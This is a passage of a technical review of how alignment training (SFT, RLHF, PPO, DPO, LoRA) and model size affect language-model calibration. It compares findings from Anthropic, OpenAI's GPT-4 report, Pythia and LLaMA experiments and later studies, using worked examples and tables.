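Parameter count does not appear in the objective, so it matters only through the reference probabilities and how closely training approaches the optimum. The KL penalty keeps a model near its reference model, which helps if the reference model is calibrated. If SFT has already made the reference model overconfident, the penalty preserves that overconfidence. Correcting it in a model of any size would require a training signal that depends on both how much probability the model gave an answer and whether the answer was right. Neither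 a fixed reward for each response nor a label for which of two responses people prefer provides such a signal.

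## The first reports, from Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI on GPT-4

Anthropic and OpenAI published early measurements of calibration before and after alignment. Anthropic compared base models of four sizes but looked only briefly at alignment. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its base model but did not disclose GPT-4's size. Later papers cite both reports, sometimes for claims the experiments didn't test.

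### Four sizes of base model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four had the same kind of pretraining, on 850 billion tokens, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size.

The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and from MMLU, TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The prompt labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, then ended with "Answer:", so a single token identified each option. In some runs, the prompt also included solved examples before the question.

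The team drew a calibration chart by pooling the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, and sorting them into ten bins of equal size. They calculated the ECE from only the top answer to each question, which they note gives a larger figure than counting every option.

Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and the largest models were well calibrated. Their calibration was reasonably good without solved examples and better with five. They were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, where a model that simply reproduced common beliefs would often be wrong. This is likely because the exam format leads a model to predict text from an answer key.

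Larger models were also more accurate, but accuracy alone does not seem to explain the trend. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across individual BIG-Bench tasks.

The good results depended on the format. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the text of an option instead of its letter, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even the 52B model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. It is evidently easier for a base model to compare several concrete answers than to judge whether any of them is right.

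Kadavath and colleagues tested that second ability more directly by showing the model one proposed answer and asking whether it was true or false. On answers taken from BIG-Bench, the 52B model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. But when it judged its own answers without solved examples, the probability it gave to "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

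Later work casts some doubt on how general the size trend is. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration over the meaning of a model's freely worded answers and found that it did not depend significantly on size among base models. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Both findings may hold if small models have particular trouble with lettered options, but then part of the improvement Anthropic saw would come from larger models handling the exam format better.

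### One temperature for an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they call a quick experiment on RLHF models that Anthropic had trained, from the same base models, to be helpful and harmless. The models' calibration looked very poor on three evaluations, which did not surprise the team, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on all three.

The same temperature worked on all three tests, which is a clue to how alignment changed the logits. Success on one test would be a weaker clue, because researchers normally fit a temperature on questions with known answers, and some value will nearly always bring average confidence into line with accuracy.

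Two invented cases show why. In one, alignment multiplies every logit by 2.5. In the other, it adds a fixed bonus to the top answer's logit, as the reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ did in the earlier examples. The table shows two questions. On the first, the base model gave its top answer a probability of 0.55 and the other three 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. On the second, it gave its top answer 0.95 and split the rest equally among the others.

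| Effect of alignment | Calibrated base confidence | After alignment | After temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits multiplied by 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Logits multiplied by 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| Fixed bonus for top answer | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Fixed bonus for top answer | 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.79 |

If alignment multiplies the logits, the temperature reverses its effect exactly on every question. If alignment adds a fixed bonus, a temperature of 2.5 is about right for the uncertain question but leaves the model far too underconfident on the easy one, so an easy test and a hard test would need different temperatures.

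Anthropic's result therefore suggests that its RLHF did something closer to multiplying the logits. The formula for the RLHF optimum allows this. If the reward for each answer is proportional to the logarithm of its reference probability, so that $r_k = c \log \rho_k$, the new probabilities are proportional to $\rho_k^{\,1 + c/\beta}$. With $c/\beta = 1.5$, this multiplies the logits by 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

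The evidence is still limited. The three evaluations might have been similar in difficulty, in which case a single temperature could have worked for all of them regardless of how alignment affected calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct. They had base models of four sizes but reported no size trend for the RLHF models, so their finding that calibration improves with size applies only to the base models.

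### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contains the best-known illustration of alignment harming calibration. Two plots compare the base model with the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI took the model's log-probabilities for A, B, C and D on each question, grouped them by confidence, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's plot follows the diagonal closely, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training the ECE is 0.074, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had significantly hurt calibration.

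The error increases roughly tenfold, but the ratio is not very informative because the starting value is so close to zero. The absolute error is more useful, but its size depends on whether the calculation includes all four options for each question, as the plots do, and OpenAI did not specify this. If the printed ECE does include all four, it is not directly comparable with the usual figure, which includes only top answers.

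On the question where alignment moved the probabilities from 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the top answer is overconfident by 0.35. The other three are underconfident by 0.19, 0.12 and 0.04, which also add up to 0.35 because the top answer's gain has to come from the rest. The average gap over all four options is 0.175, half the gap for the top answer.

By that reasoning, an ECE of 0.074 over all options would mean a gap of about 0.15 for GPT-4's top answers. That is within the 0.14 to 0.20 range that Xiao and colleagues found for their four poorly calibrated open models, although on different questions. If OpenAI instead counted only top answers, as Anthropic did for its ECE, the gap is 0.074.

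As a rough check, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU as a whole, so its top-answer ECE there could be at most 0.136 if it was overconfident throughout. A gap of 0.15 would therefore require the subset to be harder than MMLU as a whole. A gap of 0.074 would be a little over half the maximum. Either way, GPT-4 was considerably more overconfident than it appears from the small printed number.

### Accuracy hardly moved

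An appendix to the same report compares the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI took this as a sign that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

The comparison, together with the calibration plots, suggests that alignment changed GPT-4's confidence much more than its choice of answers. This would happen if alignment had mainly sharpened the probabilities, as a lower temperature does, and it fits Anthropic's results with a temperature of 2.5. But it does not prove that GPT-4's overconfidence was as easy to correct. The exams used different questions from the MMLU subset in the plots, and two models can have the same average score while answering many questions differently. OpenAI did not publish a version of the second plot with an adjusted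 temperature.

A developer who tracked only exam scores could have missed the damage, because those scores rose by 0.3 points. Kalai and colleagues make the related argument that optimising models for most tests encourages confident falsehoods. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

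### What the GPT-4 figure leaves open about size

Researchers often cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI et al., 2024", after a later revision. Its calibration figure is not evidence that alignment harms calibration less in larger models, because it covers only GPT-4, whose parameter count OpenAI did not disclose. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, but it published no calibration plots for them.

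The figure does not separate the stages of alignment either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report to support the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. The plots show that GPT-4's post-training as a whole harmed calibration, but any one stage could have caused all of the harm.

Experiments on open models have given conflicting results about which training stage harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused most of the loss of calibration and that RLHF added little. Either explanation would be compatible with the GPT-4 plots.

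*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), another early paper, did suggest that calibration may improve with scale. It bases this on a comparison of GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of the answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

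The difference is large, and GPT-4's higher overall accuracy is not enough to explain it. If both base models were calibrated and alignment used the same reward and penalty, answers given a probability of 0.96 after alignment would be equally accurate in both models. Either the base models' calibration or the alignment training must therefore have differed. Model size is one possible explanation, but GPT-4 was also a new generation of model, and OpenAI did not publish the training details needed to isolate the effect of size.

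### Later disclosures

The GPT-4 plots appear to have had no successor. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, reprinted the 2023 figure to illustrate calibration before and after reinforcement learning. None of the nine releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed in 2026 included calibration results. No comparable pair from a frontier laboratory has come to light for 2025 or 2026, though a company may have included one in a less prominent document.

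Outsiders can still measure some aligned models through the token probabilities that a developer makes available. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports such measurements for two later OpenAI models on MMLU. GPT-4o Mini had a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions, and the more capable GPT-4o did on 22.7%. These figures don't establish an effect of size, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model and there are no base models to compare them with. They also don't measure calibration on their own, since complete confidence is a fault only when the answer is wrong.

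These figures show a practical limit on recalibration. If a model's recorded confidence is 1.0 on nearly half the questions, any correction that uses only that number must give all of them the same new value. Setting that value to the group's actual accuracy makes it calibrated on average but doesn't identify which answers in the group are wrong. This kind of correction, applied after some transformations of the raw confidence, reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 4.8% or less on every benchmark in the paper.

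## Pythia at eight sizes and LLaMA-7B through alignment

Open models remove the main obstacle to interpreting the GPT-4 comparison, because their sizes are public and anyone can train them further. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues measured calibration in base models of many sizes, mainly the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They also took one base model, LLaMA-7B, through SFT and RLHF. They calculated ECE with ten bins and published the values only as charts, so the direction of an effect is usually clearer than its size.

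### What counts as a correct prediction

Both sets of experiments use the same three tests. In the plain text test, the model predicts the next token at a random position in a document from the Pile, a large collection of English text. In the facts test, it predicts the first token of a name in Wikipedia extracts from T-REx, a dataset that labels where the names of people, places and other entities occur. Only the first token is tested because a model that gets it right will usually get the rest. These two tests use 100,000 samples each. The third test is MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt, where the correct prediction is the letter in the answer key.

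The facts test measures more than calibration. Suppose that after "She was born in", a well-calibrated model gives "a" a probability of 0.40, as in "a small village", and "Warsaw" 0.35. Its top prediction is "a", but the test includes only places where a name comes next, so "a" is always wrong. Even a perfect predictor of text could therefore have an ECE well above zero, and a model could improve its score partly by getting better at predicting when a name comes next.

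### Eight sizes of base model

Pythia is well suited to studying size because all eight models were trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order. On plain text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size, with little difference between the smallest model and the largest. This fits the argument from the training loss, since the models were trained to predict such text. On facts, both accuracy and calibration improved clearly with size.

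At every size, accuracy on MMLU was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but ECE fell steadily as the models grew. Higher accuracy cannot explain this improvement, because the maximum ECE for an overconfident model is 1 minus its accuracy, which was close to 0.75 for all eight models.

Calibration can improve without any gain in knowledge if a model that is guessing becomes less confident. Suppose two models each guess on 100 questions and get 25 right. If one has a confidence of 0.45 on every question and the other 0.30, their ECEs are 0.20 and 0.05. As Pythia's size increased, its confidence followed this pattern, moving into a lower and narrower range.

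Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models might be more aware of their own capability, but the data support a weaker claim. A model that could tell which questions it could answer would be more confident on those than on the rest, and a measure of discrimination such as AUROC would detect the difference. Uniformly low confidence requires only that the model has no strong preference for one letter. Small models may have such preferences for irrelevant reasons, such as how often each letter appeared in the solved examples.

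The team also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through its training. On plain text, ECE fell early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it has finished learning. On facts, the earliest checkpoints had almost no correct predictions at any level of confidence. On MMLU, accuracy hardly changed while ECE mostly fell, but ECE rose again at the final checkpoint, after 143,000 steps. The team suggests overfitting as a possible cause but could not test this because Pythia has no later checkpoints. The rise is a reason to be cautious about small differences between neighbouring model sizes.

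All three tests concern one token that follows text written by people. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies base models continuing from their own output. A model is calibrated in this sense if its average uncertainty per token while generating text equals its average loss on human text. The uncertainty instead grows as the text gets longer, because the model's errors accumulate. For Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to this problem on Wikipedia articles and stories. On computer code, the fitted trend implies that the calibration error roughly halves over the same range. The advantage of larger base models therefore depends on the task and may be close to zero on long passages of ordinary prose.

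### The other model families

Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on four more model families to check how calibration changes with size. Calibration improved with every increase in size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but LLaMA had outliers. They conclude that factors other than size may influence the trend, and that a firmer answer would need families with more closely spaced sizes.

Pythia's steady improvement on MMLU across eight sizes is much stronger evidence that calibration improves with size than the same pattern across LLaMA-2's three sizes, even though Pythia is the weaker model. If size had no effect, ECE would still decrease with each larger model one time in six for three sizes, but only one time in 40,320 for eight.

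Unlike a base model, FLAN-T5 is already instruction-tuned. Google made it by fine-tuning an earlier model, T5, on a large collection of language tasks. Its results show that larger models can be better calibrated after SFT as well as before it. Determining how much calibration each size lost would also require the same measurements on T5 before instruction tuning.

### Alpaca and OpenAssistant

For the alignment experiments, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions and responses. Alpaca contains 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which the team took 11,000 single exchanges in English. They sampled the datasets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs. With 11,000 pairs and 128 pairs per step, an epoch is about 86 steps.

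SFT generally harmed calibration on all three tests, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed it most. The model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated. On MMLU, it surpassed the original LLaMA's calibration after one epoch, but its calibration worsened over the next two. Zhu and colleagues think the early improvement may come from the model's new ability to follow instructions.

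They attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. One plausible mechanism is that repetitive responses are easier to predict, so a model trained on them learns to be confident and stays confident on new questions. But they describe their explanation as mostly intuition, and the datasets also differ in other ways, such as Alpaca being synthetic and OpenAssistant being written by people.

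Later experiments make it unlikely that synthetic data is the problem in itself. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three base models on Alpaca and two newer datasets, one of which, OpenHermes, is also synthetic. The table gives ECE on MMLU after ordinary SFT.

| SFT dataset | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
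| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.343 |
| Tulu3 | 0.096 | 0.050 | 0.341 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.353 |

Alpaca was again the worst dataset for two of the models, and OpenHermes was the best. For Gemma2-2B, the dataset made little difference. The three datasets also differ in size, so these results do not isolate the effect of diversity either.

Which dataset harms calibration more also depends on the model. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested similar models on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. OpenHermes raised Gemma2-2B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317, while Tulu3 raised it only to 0.185. For Mistral-7B the order was reversed, as ECE rose from 0.041 to 0.053 with OpenHermes and to 0.066 with Tulu3. On a harder multilingual test with up to ten options, both datasets slightly lowered Mistral's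 ECE. SFT usually harms calibration, but how much depends on the combination of model, data and test.

The prompt format can further worsen calibration. In the alignment experiments, Zhu and colleagues placed a short instruction before each test, such as "Finish this sentence:" for plain text. People normally use aligned models through a chat template, which adds markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured the effects of instruction tuning and the chat template separately in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.131, and the chat template added only another 0.027.

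### One epoch or three

In almost every SFT run, calibration got worse with more training, whereas longer pretraining generally improved it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of the instruction datasets and expect larger, more diverse ones to do less harm.

The explanation fits the earlier account of repeated passes, in which a model starts to memorise individual responses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a matching pattern over about ten epochs of SFT, with the uncertainty of a model's output dropping markedly after each epoch. If the model were only learning the general style of the responses, there would be no obvious reason for the drops to follow the end of each epoch.

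Longer training has a less regular effect on discrimination. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined six models before and after SFT on translation, reading comprehension or mathematics. It measured how well twelve confidence scores, based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers, ranked good outputs above bad ones. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104, and it could change sharply from one epoch to the next. Scores based on token probabilities tended towards overconfidence, consistent with the LLaMA-7B results, but a more overconfident model was not necessarily worse at ranking its answers.

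### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is, up to a constant factor on the second term,

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and training changes only these two. In LLaMA-7B, the matrices in question have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights each. Zhu and colleagues gave $B$ eight columns and $A$ eight rows, which makes 65,536 trained weights per matrix. They adapted two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, for a total of about 4.2 million trained weights, or 0.06% of the model.

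Models trained with LoRA were better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones on all three tests. Extra epochs usually raised the LoRA models' ECE by only about 0.001, while the calibration of the fully fine-tuned models got visibly worse. On MMLU, LoRA training on Alpaca improved calibration over the original LLaMA after one epoch, as full fine-tuning on OpenAssistant had.

The team suggests that LoRA preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. A simpler possibility is that the LoRA models learned less from the new data. The two methods also used different learning rates, and dropout, which limits memorisation, is listed only in LoRA's settings. A fairer comparison would stop training when both methods predicted unseen responses equally well, then measure calibration.

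Other studies have not found a general advantage for LoRA. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to classify hate speech and found that the two methods gave comparable calibration, though LoRA showed some tendency towards overconfidence. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found that the methods gave roughly equal calibration for RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on standard language tasks. Freezing some of the weights LoRA adds lowered ECE further but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

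In one test, LoRA produced much worse calibration than full fine-tuning. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning produced a mean confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018. The larger of two LoRA versions had a lower mean confidence, 0.80, but a higher ECE, 0.149.

These results are compatible if LoRA mainly limits how much a model changes during fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B already had useful probabilities for exam questions, and little in the instruction data required changing them, so a smaller change was an advantage. RoBERTa had to learn a new classification task and was tested on it, so a smaller change could keep it from fully learning good probabilities for that task. LoRA is therefore a reasonable way to protect calibration that a model already has, but not to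 create it.

### Why PPO seemed to do little harm

The last experiment added RLHF, with preferences from GPT-4 rather than people. GPT-4 ranked responses to Alpaca instructions from three language models, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. They then ran PPO for three epochs, starting from the LLaMA-7B model already trained on Alpaca for three epochs. ECE did not rise significantly, and it did not worsen as PPO continued.

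Zhu and colleagues conclude in the text that RLHF might not further harm the calibration of a model that has already had instruction tuning. In their summary of findings, they go further and say that RLHF helps maintain calibration. The experiment cannot support this stronger claim, and there are several reasons to expect little change given how they ran PPO.

They also used LoRA for PPO, and their SFT results show that LoRA can keep ECE nearly constant from epoch to epoch. The PPO learning rate was also about a twentieth of the one they used for SFT with LoRA. A small change in calibration might therefore reflect a small change in the model. They do not list the strength of the KL penalty, which would help show how far PPO could have moved the model.

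The starting point also matters, because SFT on Alpaca had already made the model overconfident. In the earlier worked example, a reward for the top answer raised confidence from 0.55 to 0.90. If SFT has already raised confidence to 0.90, the same reward raises it only to about 0.985. Equally strong training therefore has much less room to raise ECE when the model is already overconfident.

The KL penalty also tends to preserve any overconfidence in the starting model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a related result in a simplified setting, where training with such a penalty cannot make a model's answers more diverse. Stable calibration after PPO may therefore mean that PPO preserved the harm from SFT.

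Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the methods more directly in *Know When You're Wrong* and got a different result. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data with SFT, DPO and GRPO. SFT lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so SFT taught the model how often answers to such questions are right. Alpaca's general requests and responses don't teach this. The starting model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT had existing miscalibration to correct.

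*The Alignment Paradox* reports similar evidence from a model trained in the usual order. It traces an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe and finds that DPO more than doubled the number of confident errors left by SFT. Together with the damage to calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found after DPO, this result makes it hard to treat preference training as harmless in general. The PPO result on LLaMA-7B is best read as a finding about one light round of training on an already overconfident model. A harder test would have been to run PPO on all the weights, starting from the better-calibrated model trained for one epoch on OpenAssistant.

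### Size and alignment varied separately

The experiments support the claims that larger base models are usually better calibrated, at least on short predictions, and that SFT on a small dataset usually harms calibration. The paper does not test whether larger models lose less calibration in alignment, and this does not follow from the other two claims.

| Models | Before alignment | After SFT | After SFT and PPO |
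|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, eight sizes | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| LLaMA-7B | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Larger LLaMA models | Measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| FLAN-T5, several sizes | Not measured | Measured | Not applicable |

The harm is a model's ECE after alignment minus its ECE before. Testing whether it shrinks with model size requires both values for at least two sizes, but only LLaMA-7B has both. Suppose a small base model has an ECE of 0.10 and a large one 0.04. If alignment adds 0.10 to each, the aligned models have ECEs of 0.20 and 0.14. The large model is still better calibrated, but alignment harmed both equally. If alignment instead adds 0.16 to the large model's ECE, both models end up at 0.20, and the large model loses the advantage it had after pretraining.

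Zhu and colleagues, who hope to help developers build trustworthy assistants, nevertheless list increasing model size as a possible way to improve calibration. That advice assumes the advantage survives alignment, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that it always does. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) prove that, for a given vocabulary, models with wider internal layers can concentrate their probability more sharply. Larger models usually have wider layers, so they have more capacity to become overconfident during SFT. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning makes generated text less uncertain, and that it reduces uncertainty too much in the largest models.

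Models of nearly the same size can also lose very different amounts of calibration. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.044 | 0.213 | 0.169 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.012 | 0.223 | 0.211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.054 |

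Mistral's increase was about four times Llama's. Accuracy may explain part of the difference, since it rose by about four percentage points for Llama and stayed almost the same for the other two, but that is far too little to explain all of it. The developers' choices in pretraining and alignment must matter a great deal, and anyone comparing models of different sizes could easily mistake the effect of those choices for an effect of size.

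The Pythia models would allow a cleaner comparison, since they differ in size but share their training data. Researchers could fine-tune all eight on the same instructions with the same settings and measure ECE before and after. MMLU would be a poor choice because none of these models does much better than guessing on it. Accuracy on the facts test rises with size, so that test could show whether larger models lose less calibration.

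## Llama models from 7B to 70B, before and after alignment

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of models from the same family at several sizes, before and after alignment. The Pythia and LLaMA-7B experiments did not include this comparison. The paper pairs Llama base models with Vicuna, and Llama-2 base models with Llama-2-Chat, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Vicuna is Llama after SFT on conversations that people had with ChatGPT, while Meta used both SFT and RLHF for Llama-2-Chat. These models are now old, but the design separates size from alignment better than the GPT-4 plots do.

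### The gap at every size

The seven tasks were MMLU, HellaSwag and OpenbookQA (everyday and scientific common sense), TruthfulQA, LogiQA, and two classification tasks, one on toxic comments and one on film reviews. The team converted them all into questions with lettered options and ran each task with no solved examples and with five, using two prompt formats. In one format, the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the model continued with a letter such as A. In the other, the options were labelled (A), (B) and so on, and the prompt supplied the opening bracket of the answer.

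Averaged over tasks and formats, every aligned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Alignment made the smaller models more accurate, but this advantage shrank with size and sometimes reversed, while the calibration gap remained large. On these tests, alignment therefore worsened the largest models' calibration with little or no gain in accuracy.

The gap may have narrowed somewhat while remaining large. The averages appear only in a chart, but there are more precise figures for Llama-2-Chat 70B on individual MMLU subjects. Its ECE was 0.05 in high-school government and politics, 0.31 in professional law and 0.37 in moral scenarios. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.37 only if its accuracy is 63% or lower, so the model must often have been wrong in the subjects with the worst figures. This fits the prediction that large models lose their advantage on questions that are hard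 for them.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found a similar pattern across 14 aligned models and five multiple-choice tests. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones did not have a significantly lower ECE (the correlation was −0.21). The more accurate models' probabilities were better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. For Llama-2-Chat, AUROC was 0.57 at 7B, 0.60 at 13B and 0.69 at 70B. With only 14 models, the true correlation between accuracy and ECE could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models may still be substantially better calibrated. The study tested no base models, so it measured how overconfident aligned models are but not how much calibration they lost in alignment.

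### Format uncertainty and answer uncertainty

Without examples, the base models had a high ECE because they were underconfident rather than overconfident, especially when the prompt did not supply a bracket. He and colleagues used the top letter's probability over the whole vocabulary and did not divide it by the total for the four letters, which was low. After "Answer:", a base model assigns much of its probability to other continuations, such as the text of an option or an explanation.

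He and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty here. Format uncertainty concerns whether the reply will begin with a letter at all. Answer uncertainty concerns which letter it will be, given that it begins with one. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $F$ the format of that reply, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The first factor is the answer part, and the second is the format part, which is the total probability of all replies in that format. This is the product rule for probabilities. It assumes only that each reply has exactly one format, so no other format contributes to the reply's probability.

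Suppose A is right on 55% of a set of questions. The table gives invented values for a base model and an aligned model.

| Model | Examples | Reply begins with a letter, $p(F \mid x)$ | A, given a letter, $p(A \mid x,F)$ | Measured confidence, $p(A \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Base | Five | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aligned | None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Aligned | Five | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

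Five solved examples make it almost certain that the model will reply with a letter, but they hardly change which letter. This is enough to fix the base model's calibration, because its answer part was already right. The aligned model already replies with a letter nearly every time. Its error is in the answer part, so examples cannot remove it and may slightly increase the measured overconfidence. He et al. likewise found that examples sharply reduced the ECE of the base models, while the ECE of the aligned models changed little or rose.

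Prompts that already end in "(" provide a further check. They nearly settle the answer's format, so examples should matter less. The difference between no examples and five was indeed much smaller with these prompts.

Much of the base models' underconfidence therefore comes from how the team measured it. Dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four, as Xiao and colleagues do, would raise 0.11 to 0.55 (0.11/0.20), even without examples. The undivided figures make the base models look worse calibrated than they are, so the comparison without examples probably understates the harm from alignment.

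The explanation also assumes that the answer part of a base model is well calibrated. This has been observed but not proven, and it held most consistently for the largest base model, Llama-2-70B.

### AlpacaFarm and Zephyr, stage by stage

To find out when the answer part changes, He and colleagues followed two 7B models through alignment, testing them on MMLU with the bracket and no examples. AlpacaFarm was trained from Llama with SFT, then PPO, and Zephyr was trained from Mistral with SFT, then DPO.

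In AlpacaFarm, confidence rose at both stages. In Zephyr, it stayed the same during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The Mistral model after SFT was the only aligned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. Neither recipe included much training on what MMLU tests, so confidence on exam questions rose as a side effect of training on general conversation. The bracket's probability also changed at every stage, by varying amounts.

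Nakkiran and colleagues later compared models from the Zephyr recipe using a method that removes almost all format uncertainty. They put five examples in the prompt, drew 50 free-text replies to each question and grouped the replies by meaning. They measured confidence as the share of replies in the largest group. Grouping adds up an answer's probability over all its phrasings, so a shift from one phrasing to another doesn't affect confidence. The miscalibration they found after DPO must therefore come from the probabilities of the answers themselves.

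Huang and colleagues also examined the next stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. Confident errors became even more common after this stage. Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself protect calibration, as the earlier example of the perfect grader also suggests.

### Teaching the format or the choice

Ordinary alignment changes format and answers together, so He and colleagues designed a small task in which they could train each one separately. The model had to pick which of four options matched an English word in the question. Llama-7B picked correctly 70% of the time before training.

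In the SFT versions, the loss counted only the bracket ("Format"), only the letter ("Choice") or both ("Mixed"). In the DPO versions, the preferred and rejected replies differed in format, such as "(A)" versus "It's (A)", in the letter chosen, or in both. The team trained with LoRA, one example at a time, measured accuracy on the word task after 500 steps, and then tested the models on MMLU.

| Training | Accuracy on the word task | Calibration on MMLU |
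|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | Baseline, with five examples |
| SFT-Format | 63.5% | Close to baseline |
| DPO-Format | 95.8% | Close to baseline |
| SFT-Choice | 100% | Overconfident |
| SFT-Mixed | 100% | Overconfident |
| DPO-Choice | 100% | Most overconfident |
| DPO-Mixed | 99.95% | Overconfident |

Training the model to begin its answers with a bracket barely changed its confidence on MMLU, but training it to choose an option by finding a matching word made it overconfident, even though that task is unrelated to MMLU subjects such as law and virology.

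SFT-Choice had this effect even though its cross-entropy loss favours calibration, probably because the word task leaves nothing to be uncertain about. A model that gets every question right is well calibrated at a confidence near 1, and becomes miscalibrated only when it is just as confident on harder questions. The SFT run of Xie and colleagues avoided this mismatch because its training questions came from the same tasks as the test.

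DPO separates format from choice less cleanly. The probability of the reply "(A)" is the probability of the bracket times that of the letter after it, and DPO can raise either. If the letter shared by the two replies is the correct one, DPO-Format also trains the choice somewhat, which would explain why accuracy on the word task rose from 70% to 96%. The model still remained calibrated on MMLU, so improving how a model chooses answers does not necessarily make it overconfident.

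He and colleagues present these tests as a proof of concept. They used a single 7B model and a very narrow task. In an ordinary conversation, no bracket marks where the format ends and the answer begins, so developers cannot simply restrict training to the format.

### Why PPO could look harmful in one study and harmless in another

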